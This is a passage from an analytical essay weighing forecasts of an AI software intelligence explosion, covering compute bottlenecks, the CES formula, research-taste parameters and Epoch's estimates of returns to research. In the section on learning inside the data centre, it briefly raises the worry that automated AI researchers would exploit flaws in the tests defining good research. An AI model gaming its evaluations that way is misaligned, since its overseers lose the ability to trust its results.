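Barnett agreed with Erdil about almost everything except timing. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, Erdil said in about 35 years and Barnett said in 10 to 15. Barnett noted that his forecast was about as far from Erdil's as from Amodei's. He co-wrote the essay on broad automation and defended it throughout the podcast, so a person can hold that view without expecting a long wait.

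Barnett and Erdil disagreed partly over how many abilities AI still lacked. Barnett thought it might lack only two to four, and that if it gained one about every three years, it could have them all in 10 to 15 years. Erdil objected that the earlier abilities had taken nine orders of magnitude of growth in computing power, and that only a little over three more orders of magnitude were likely by 2030. Barnett called this a very good point but stayed optimistic because models kept mastering new tests within about a year.

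Another disagreement was over how well training in one area carries over to others. Barnett had been surprised by how much language models could do beyond their training data, and thought fairly little extra data might give them agency. Erdil was more than 80% confident that a trillion tokens (word fragments) of data showing AIs making and carrying out plans could easily supply what was missing, but nobody had that data. Barnett suggested recording people at work until the models were good enough to succeed sometimes, then training them on their own successes. Erdil thought this was the most promising route if it worked. He gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by 2030.

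This affects the speed of takeoff only if some of the abilities are still missing when AI starts to accelerate research, because people and AIs then have to find them during takeoff.

Erdil based his forecast for remote work on revenue rather than on a count of AI's abilities. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do at home, and asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the chipmaker, would reach that level. If revenue kept growing exponentially at the same rate, it would take seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. On his preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, and reaching $20 trillion takes decades. He put the chance of full automation within ten years at 30%.

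As a cross-check, he estimated that in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined. His median in the essay was about 20 years, but on the podcast a month earlier he had said "maybe 30 years" for nearly the same milestone. This suggests that he didn't hold either number very firmly.

The cross-check assumes that the first AIs capable of all remote work won't be much faster than people, as Erdil expects. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than humans at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at longer tasks, such as researching and writing a report. Kokotajlo recalls that the AIs in *AI 2027* go from thinking about 20 times faster than people to about 90 times. If the advantage shrinks as tasks become more like whole jobs, the speed-ups in the takeoff forecast are too high.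 But an average over all remote work may not apply to AI research, because a company could pay extra to run a limited number of AI researchers much faster than the AIs it sells.

### Learning from the world or from the data centre

Erdil argues that wide deployment matters because it produces data. Today's models learned from text that people put on the internet over about 30 years, and no company could have written all of it just to train them. He expects later abilities to come in a similar way, from data produced by AIs working throughout the economy. As a small example, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that ChatGPT already sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. On this view, a company that kept its AI in a data centre to do research would earn less money and gather less data for improving it.

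Patel put a similar objection to Kokotajlo, who replied that AI research has an unusual advantage because it takes place on the company's own servers. The AIs run experiments, see which ideas improve the next model and learn from the results without waiting for customers. Patel worried that they would learn to exploit flaws in whatever test defined good research. Kokotajlo said the AIs could build new tests, but admitted that the process might go wrong because they lacked contact with the outside world. He also expected the company to connect them to research programmes elsewhere.

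Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for AI research itself, because the results that matter most are already in the data centre and a company can generate more whenever it has the chips. His answer is less convincing for the abilities that separate a superhuman AI researcher from AI that beats experts in every field. Servers hold no record of how a negotiation went or whether a new drug worked. If AIs can't learn such skills from existing text and a little practice, the last stage of takeoff will be slower because it has to wait for deployment.

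When Patel proposed a self-contained robot economy in the desert, modeled on the manufacturing city of Shenzhen, Erdil found it much more plausible than an explosion from software alone. He accepted that the loop could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city, because chipmaking draws on suppliers almost everywhere. But he doubted that anyone would choose the small version when wide deployment was more efficient. He thought people imagine narrow scenarios partly because they overestimate how much regulation would hold back such a valuable technology.

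Erdil and his colleagues also expected an explosion, but a different kind, which the Epoch AI essay calls a "general automation explosion." AI does more and more ordinary work, the larger economy builds more chips and factories, and growth accelerates to perhaps ten times today's rate or more. Before that, the public would live through several disruptive waves of automation. *AI 2027* leaves only months for such disruption before AI research is fully automated.

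Both sides appeal to the same economic history. For a long time more people meant more ideas, which supported still more people, and growth sped up. Alexander told Patel that this stopped around 1960, when population growth slowed, and that AI researchers would remove the limit. Barnett and Erdil rely on the same theory, arguing that AI would let an economy accumulate labour as it does capital. But in their version workers, machines and data all grow together, while in the AI Futures Project's forecast only the number of workers grows and the stock of chips stays fixed. The history therefore fits broad automation more closely, and can't show that automating research alone would be enough.

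When Patel asked Besiroglu how probable an explosion from software alone would be if AGI arrived in 2027, he answered "quite high". There would be too little computing power by then to reach AGI without a great deal of software progress, so an early date would be evidence that better software can achieve a lot. His doubts about a fast takeoff therefore rested partly on his doubts that AGI would arrive early, and anyone who shares his reasoning but expects AGI within a few years should expect a faster takeoff than he did. The inference isn't certain, because the software improvements that produced AGI might have been the last easy ones.

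## Whether limited computing power for experiments caps the speed-up

Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. A post from Epoch argued in early 2025 that this constraint would cut a software intelligence explosion short.

The post assumed that software progress needs both insight and experiments. If the two are complements, meaning that more of one yields little without more of the other, adding many AI researchers speeds up progress only until the company cannot run enough experiments. How soon that happens depends on how strongly the two limit each other. Epoch knew of no good estimate of this for AI research, so it used the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. If AI research is similar, the post concluded, the explosion would fizzle out before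 AI became even ten times as efficient.

### The formula behind the ceiling

Tom Davidson, who studies the transition to advanced AI at the research group Forethought, reconstructed the calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

pace of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

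K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Both equal 1 at today's level, so today's pace is also 1. The weight α determines how much compute counts relative to labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5, so the two count equally. ρ (rho) determines how far one input can replace the other.

If ρ is 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. If ρ is zero, every tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, without limit. If ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling. When compute (K) stays at 1 and labour (L) grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero because L is raised to a negative power, which leaves 0.5^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2, this equals 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers couldn't make progress more than 32 times faster than it is today.

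| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so the ceiling is about 6. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings between about 2 and 100.

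The forecast behind *AI 2027* is impossible anywhere in that range. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that research will be going 2,000 times faster by the time superintelligence arrives, which requires a ρ above about −0.09. If their other central estimates stayed the same, going from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about four years with a 32-fold ceiling on the speed-up and about 20 years with a 6-fold ceiling, although the company would also add chips over so long a period.

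### Why AI research may not resemble a factory

Davidson thinks the formula is a poor guide to what happens when a workforce grows a thousandfold. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of only about two. Those data count workers, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. The limits also tend to be weaker in estimates over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because a factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well at first, but eventually adopts production methods that suit its larger staff. Davidson suggests that very fast AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

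He puts more weight on the argument that research depends on how many experiments a company can run, rather than on how many chips it has. If the company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given ability. Both research labor and the number of experiments can therefore grow during a software explosion.

A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If progress depended on those experiments, it should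 have slowed down.

The historical argument is weaker for a single company than for the world. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million could still devote half of its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the final run. Davidson had the impression that companies had increased the size of their training runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident.

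His other main argument is that the ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. They could shrink experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early, whereas a washing-machine factory has no comparable options. They would also need only one route to superintelligence that doesn't depend on large experiments. One candidate is better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

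This is mostly a judgement about what such researchers could do, which Davidson based on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning. He referred readers to Kokotajlo and Lifland's forthcoming forecast for more detail, so the two works aren't separate evidence. He accepted that a sceptic could simply insist that the ceiling on the speed-up is that low.

Davidson settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He wrote that the exact value within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That understates the effect, because with 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 32 if ρ is zero but only 10 if it is −0.2, so the same research would take three times as long. Overall, he estimated a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite the shortage of compute. He defined an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of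 magnitude in less than a year without more hardware.

### Whether labour and compute are in balance today

Setting both inputs to 1 and giving them equal weights assumes that neither currently limits the other. Greenblatt objected to this assumption in a comment on the forum version of the essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He thought such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence, because companies have added compute much faster than researchers. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom, while the labour devoted to frontier AI research had grown by only three or four.

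In 2012, AI research had 100 million times less compute and 1,000 times less labour than now. If ρ is −0.4 and today's inputs are in balance, the formula implies that compute was then so scarce that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%. Greenblatt doubted that extra researchers were ever of so little use. He thought it obvious that they would have helped three or four years before he wrote, when companies had 100 times less compute.

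Greenblatt also imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think ten times slower than people, the best of whom is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff all think ten times faster than people and are all as good as OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times faster, or more. It would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

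Davidson found the historical argument against the simple formula compelling, and said it pushed him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thought the argument didn't rule out a version in which K is the number of experiments that each use, say, 1% as much compute as the largest training run. That number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude, and he guessed it had shrunk a little. Effective labour had grown perhaps tenfold in a decade, after allowing for people duplicating each other's work. The ratio of labour to experiments has therefore shifted much less than Greenblatt's figures suggest, and a ρ of −0.4 is roughly compatible with what happened.

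He defended the assumption of balance by noting that companies pay top researchers very high salaries while researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either must still be valuable. He thought the aliens were the strongest argument against his revised version, but not a fatal one, because a defender could argue that the aliens would have no use for more compute.

Greenblatt had already suggested a way to defend the idea of a low cap on the speed-up. More compute might always help, while more labour could multiply the result only up to some fixed limit. He found this somewhat plausible but remained sceptical that the limit could be as low as tenfold.

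Rough balance is possible with unequal weights, and the ceiling is very sensitive to them. With ρ at −0.4, lowering the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from about 6 to 20. A modest disagreement over the weights matters as much as the disagreement over ρ, which has been the subject of much of the debate.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Greenblatt also argued that if compute and labour were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but they seem to have done the opposite. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how strongly compute and labour complement each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in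 one year.

They look at how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily substitute compute for staff will buy much more compute per employee. The strength of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The speed-up has a ceiling if σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, but not if σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive.

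Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the analysis:

- With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58. Chips became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many that compute's share of spending rose. They behaved as if compute could replace staff.
- With frontier-sized experiments as the input, σ is −0.10. Although chips got cheaper, training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

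If the first answer is right, a software explosion is possible as long as research doesn't get harder too quickly. If the second is right, Whitfill and Wu's model allows one only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. In that case, a fixed human staff could set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs they are studying. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. Once the analysis controls for training compute, prices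 can explain only the number of employees, so a σ near zero is weak evidence about how companies use experiments.

The other data are rough too. The staff numbers include people in operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. One reader pointed out that the figures imply only about $30 million of research compute at OpenAI, which spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. In reply, one of the authors showed that such an error wouldn't bias the estimate if it was unrelated to prices, but agreed it should make people less certain.

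In their original Effective Altruism Forum post, Whitfill and Wu said that they would choose the version with frontier experiments if they had to, and that compute could be a major bottleneck. A commenter responded with a version of Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute. The commenter argued that better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and also twice as many experiments. When both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever ρ is, so limited compute no longer caps the speed-up.

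One author worked through the equations and agreed that if AI labour and experiments both become cheaper fast enough to sustain an explosion, it no longer matters whether they are complements. He called this an update to his view. The argument requires the company to keep learning from models of a fixed ability as they become cheaper to train. If it has to experiment on ever more capable models, the savings go into making them larger and the limit returns.

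More recent economic work hasn't produced a better estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data and the compute needed to train and run AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute strongly limits what labour can do, but doesn't include that limit in its model.

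### Whether the biggest advances need large experiments

A shortage of frontier-sized experiments would matter less if researchers could find the important ideas with small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorted well-known improvements in language models by whether they help at every scale or mainly with a lot of compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, published in Epoch's newsletter, Josephson (2025) presented the team's findings as evidence that the takeoff in *AI 2027* would be harder to achieve than it seems.

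The team measured each improvement by how many times more compute the older method would need to perform as well. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The estimates were 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts, which activates only part of a model for each piece of text, and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others. They classified all three as compute-dependent. The methods that helped at every scale had much smaller gains, such as 1.7 times for rotary embeddings, a better way of encoding word order. Josephson estimated that compute-dependent advances had produced perhaps 99% of the total gain.

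The team then tested some of the methods on two small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In the results below, a number under 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (stabilises training) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
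| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on the chips) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention did much less harm in the larger model, as the team predicted, but they never helped. The experiments didn't cover mixture of experts or compare the transformer with older designs, so the evidence for the biggest gains comes only from published results. The methods that were supposed to work at every scale also helped less in the larger model. Josephson's post gives their combined gain as about 3.5 times, but in the larger model it was only 1.8 times. Two model sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue.

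Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that a method that helps most at large scale may still be easy to discover at small scale. The original transformer matched or beat the best translation systems of 2017 using about 3 × 10^18 operations. That is roughly 30,000 times fewer than the 10^23 operations above which the team expects mixture of experts to be most valuable. A company with a modern data centre could run an enormous number of experiments the size of the original transformer's.

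Josephson replied to Davidson that leading companies now call an experiment small even if it uses dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips. Such experiments probably give enough information to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier-sized runs. Josephson meant this as a reason why companies with more chips stay ahead. But it also weakens the case for a low limit on the speed-up, because a company can run many more experiments on a fixed stock of chips if mid-sized ones are enough.

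In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch) examined how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to hardware equivalent to eight H100s, they could have developed half of them. However, among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Half the innovations may also account for much less than half the progress, particularly if a few large advances matter as much as Josephson thinks.

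*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports Josephson on this point. It attributes most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to transformers from an older kind of network, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Some apparent progress in software may therefore have come from the growth in computing power. If so, software would improve more slowly if a company's supply of chips were fixed, but mainly because training compute would be limited. AIs could discover a method that pays off only at scale in modest experiments and still lack the chips to benefit from it.

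### Asking researchers how much compute they need

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls. Six AI safety researchers on Slack estimated how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. Their median answer was 0.6 times as fast, with individual answers ranging from 0.2 to 1. With ten times more compute, they expected to go only 1.18 times as fast. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer about more compute was between 1.2 and 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that research at the frontier depends more on compute, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4.

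Even 0.4 suggests that research depends less on compute than Davidson's equal weights imply. With those weights, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce the pace of research to 0.32 times its original level if ρ is zero, and to 0.24 times if ρ is −0.4. But the poll can't show whether the speed-up has a ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland needed an estimate for a thirtyfold cut, so they assumed that cuts beyond tenfold would keep slowing research by roughly the same proportion, which amounts to assuming that ρ is close to zero and the ceiling is very high or absent. A ρ of −0.4 with a weight of 0.3 on compute fits the answer of 0.4 equally well, but would cap progress at about 20 times its original pace.

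The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* address the question more directly. The researchers considered a future with abundant AI labour but limited compute, and guessed that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, while stressing how uncertain they were. These are probably the interviews that Kokotajlo and Lifland used as one method of estimating the effect of a superhuman AI researcher. With about 1,000 times the labour, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times fits almost any ρ between −1 and a little below zero, so the range barely narrows the disagreement.

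The AI Futures Project's newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also produces a wide range of outcomes. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months of full research automation, while in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more compute. Lifland made his own forecast somewhat faster than the model's, partly because a company with vast amounts of labour could shift to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, a possibility the model doesn't include.

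### How much the limit matters

In a February 2026 essay on AI software progress in Epoch's newsletter, Ho asked whether compute would be a major bottleneck to a software intelligence explosion. A commenter suggested he must have meant training compute. Experiment compute would obviously be a bottleneck, the commenter wrote, and *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model were "built around that assumption". The commenter considered this a nitpick, since Ho was clear about the distinction elsewhere.

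Ho agreed that his wording was vague and said he had been thinking of both training and experiments. To be more precise, he asked how likely it was that training efficiency would improve by more than five orders of magnitude in less than a year. The commenter replied that this sounded like another way of asking whether takeoff would be fast, when the point was to find something that would help settle that.

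Ho conceded that as well and said he wanted to know how much shortages of experiment and training compute would change the probability of such an explosion. He suggested that the essay should have asked "to what extent" compute will be a bottleneck, because it isn't enough to say that experiment compute will be one.

The commenter was right that the fivefold speed-up forecast for a superhuman coder in *AI 2027* already allows for time spent waiting for experiments. Limited computing power is therefore an objection to the AI Futures Project's view only if it slows research more than the project assumed in its forecasts.

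If human researchers made AI software three times as efficient every year, they would take about ten and a half years to achieve the five orders of magnitude in Ho's definition. Doing it in one year requires an average speed-up of more than ten, even if research never gets harder. A speed-up ceiling of 6 rules that out, and a ceiling of 32 allows it only if the growing difficulty of research slows progress by less than a factor of about three.

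## Whether AI researchers improve faster than AI research gets harder

Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if AI researchers improve fast enough to compensate. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model expresses this condition as a comparison between two numbers, m and β (beta). Epoch researchers have estimated a closely related ratio from the history of software, but in November 2025 Ho and Whitfill argued that the data and theory behind such estimates are too weak to settle the question.

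### From better software to better research

In the model's feedback loop, improvements in a company's software also improve its AIs' research taste. Lifland told AXRP that a company whose taste becomes five times better gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute. The model calculates "research effort" by multiplying taste by experiment throughput, which is roughly the number of experiments the company can run. More research effort raises software efficiency faster, which improves taste again.

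The model also includes better coding, but the gains from it level off. Lifland recalled that with unlimited coding labour, but no better taste and no more chips, research would go about 15 times faster. That figure is very uncertain, and a commenter under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reported the team's 90% range as 2 to 201. Taste has a limit as well, but until AIs reach it, every improvement multiplies the value of every experiment. The AI Futures Project therefore expects taste to drive any software intelligence explosion. It prefers this approach to Davidson and Houlden's, which converted all software gains into an equivalent number of extra workers, a unit the project considers much less natural.

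While people and AIs work side by side, the model replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's and averages the taste of everyone left. The average rises slowly at first, because the AI replaces only the weakest researchers. The commenter objected that a company's best few researchers matter more than an average suggests, since they can set the direction for everyone else. If so, replacing mediocre researchers would speed up research less than it does in the model. One of the model's developers replied that the team had meant to change the averaging but didn't get to it in time.

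### The condition for acceleration

The model takes its central equation from the economist Chad Jones's work on how research produces growth:

rate of increase in S = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β states how quickly research gets harder. If β were zero, a constant research effort would raise S by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. Dividing both sides by S shows this more clearly:

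percentage growth of S = S^(−β) × research effort

The other number, m, states how quickly taste improves. It is the number of doublings of taste that a company gets from one doubling of effective compute. If training compute stays fixed, effective compute grows only as fast as S, so taste is proportional to S^m. If the company also runs experiments at a constant rate, research effort is proportional to S^m too, and the equation becomes:

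percentage growth of S ∝ S^m × S^(−β) = S^(m−β)

When m is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, because progress accelerates without more chips or better coding. In the simple formula, S reaches infinity in finite time, but the full model caps taste, so progress eventually slows.

Each time S doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(m−β). Each doubling therefore takes 13% less time than the last if m exceeds β by 0.2, and about 15% more if m falls short of β by 0.2. The table shows how long a 100,000-fold gain would take if the first doubling took one month. Davidson and Ho each used a gain of this size to define a software explosion.

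| m − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 13% shorter | 7 months |
| 0 | The same | 17 months |
| −0.067 | 5% longer | 2 years |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 5 years |

The third row is the model's median case, in which β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. To make its software ten times as efficient, the company must increase the total research it has ever done by a factor of 10^0.315, or about 2.1. That efficiency gain improves taste by a factor of only 10^0.248, or about 1.8, so taste improves slightly less than the required research grows.

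The AI Futures Project describes the same case as one in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but it is counting doublings of uplift (how many times faster research goes with AI's help), not of software efficiency. When only taste is improving, one doubling of uplift takes about four doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 5% longer than the one before, so each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer.

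In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new median case, taste alone no longer produces an explosion, but the uncertainty is large. Under Lifland's parameters, m exceeds β in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in *AI 2027*. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have acceleration at least that strong.

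The model's forecasts of takeoff length depend on more than m and β, so the 38% isn't the probability of a fast takeoff. In the median case, the 100,000-fold gain takes about two years, compared with 17 months if progress neither sped up nor slowed down. The simulations also add chips and better coding, so some reach superintelligence quickly even though m is below β. An explosion can also be slow. If the first doubling took a year, the gain in the top row would take seven years.

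### Estimating how fast taste improves

Nobody has measured m directly, so the AI Futures Project combines two estimates. The first estimate is the gap between a median and a top researcher at an AI company, which the team took mostly from surveys. According to the comment on the forum version, the team assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. The second is how quickly AI crosses this gap. To estimate this, the team looked at other skills in which AI has already gone from average to the best human performance, and compared that progress with the growth in effective compute.

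Together, a gap of 3.7 and an m of 0.248 imply that effective compute has to grow about 200-fold to take AI from the median researcher's taste to the top researcher's. If 64-fold growth were enough, m would equal β. It would also equal β if AI still needed 200-fold growth but top researchers were 5.3 times as good as median ones, rather than 3.7 times. A survey of a few people's impressions can't reliably distinguish 3.7 from 5.3, so it can't establish which side of the threshold AI research is on.

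The AI Futures Project infers that its new model is less explosive than *AI 2027* mainly because taste improves more slowly in it, so AIs take longer to cross the human range. The earlier forecast had already estimated the gap between researchers, and the project considers its new estimate of how quickly research gets harder fairly favourable to an explosion.

The model also has to extrapolate far beyond the best human researcher. In the model, each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies the value of experiments by the same factor. The top researcher is about three standard deviations above the median. A researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good as the median researcher's. The commenter had no idea whether that was right.

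One of the authors replied that the limit on taste makes the real curve flatter than this, but that the pattern is a good approximation near the human range. A survey of 12 people gave him some support, because in their answers each step from the 90th percentile to the top was worth about as much as each step from the median to the top. He advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt".

Another commenter disputed that taste is a general ability. He described it as rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, learned by running experiments or from people who have run them. In his view, these rules become less reliable as the field moves into new territory, so an AI that had read every textbook would start with an advantage but would still need new experiments to keep its taste up to date. He expected longer thinking to help somewhat, with quickly diminishing returns.

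If he is right, the historical speed of improvement may overstate how fast AIs would improve in a software explosion. Past AIs crossed the human range while companies were adding chips, which let them run more experiments. If the number of chips were fixed, software could improve many times over before researchers gained much new experience. More efficient software could make up for this only if small experiments are informative enough, which is uncertain. The growth of taste therefore depends on how informative they are, as does the ceiling on research speed. In the model, taste depends on effective compute, and experience has no separate role.

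### Estimating how fast research gets harder

Lifland told AXRP that the team estimates β by starting its simulation in about 2012 or 2015 and making it reproduce how AI research has gone since. He thought earlier attempts had borrowed the number from similar fields or estimated it very crudely.

A simplified example shows the logic. Suppose research effort had grown by 41% a year while software efficiency tripled every year. If both had grown steadily, β would be the ratio of their growth rates in logarithms:

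β = log 1.41 ÷ log 3 = 0.31

If software efficiency had only doubled each year, the same formula would give 0.50, because slower past progress for the same effort means that research gets harder faster. The result is therefore sensitive to the finding, discussed above, that much apparent progress in algorithms depended on growing computing power. If true software progress was slower than it seems, β should be higher. The estimate of m should rise too, since AI would have improved just as much with less growth in effective compute. But some of that growth came from chips, so m should rise by a smaller proportion than β, which would make an explosion less likely.

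METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same equation with a different feedback loop. Its research input consists of labour and compute. As software improves, AI can do a larger share of research tasks, so people concentrate on the rest. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human attention. The author, who built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours, assumed that human labour remains the bottleneck, so the model covers only the approach to full automation. Its formula divides by the share of tasks left for people and is undefined once that share reaches zero, which is when taste matters most to the AI Futures Project.

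### What Epoch found in other kinds of software

Epoch's work on diminishing returns began before *AI 2027*. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used a slightly more general version of the equation:

percentage growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects that doubling the number of researchers may less than double the pace of research, because they duplicate each other's work. The important number is the returns to research, r, which equals λ ÷ β. If doubling the research input eventually makes software twice as efficient, r is 1. If it makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

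When AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If research input grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates when r is above 1. The same threshold applies to the ratio m ÷ β in the AI Futures Project's model, which is 0.79 in the median case. The forecast behind *AI 2027* used an r of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another.

In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a short account of the 2024 work, the team presented r as crucial to the dynamics of growth and potentially to the pace of AI development. They estimated it for five kinds of software:

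| Software | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the program Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | Not given; standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

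Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which seems to favour an explosion. The fifth, for chess, is below 1 and is by far the best supported. Stockfish's developers publish each version's strength and how many test games they run, so Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily record of testing. The chess estimate is still close enough to 1 that they couldn't rule out a true value above it.

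For each of the other four, the team had only one average rate of progress for the whole period. They combined it with the number of people publishing papers on the subject and with very broad starting assumptions, under which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5. One rate of progress narrowed the range a lot, but it wasn't enough to test whether the equation described the field correctly. The rate for SAT solvers is particularly rough, because it combines another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual rule that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years.

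Chess also showed that a simpler method can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while testing grew by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, well above the threshold. The team's more careful method, which tracks how progress responded to changes in testing over time, gave an estimate about a third as large.

Erdil and colleagues had even less confidence in the equation for the economy as a whole, which Jones devised it to describe. They fitted it to American productivity between 1948 and 2014 and couldn't reject the hypothesis that the measured amount of research had no effect. Both productivity and research had risen fairly steadily, so almost any other steadily rising quantity might have fitted too. They concluded that people who believe the equation must have other reasons to believe it, not that research is useless.

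### Poor data and a stretched model

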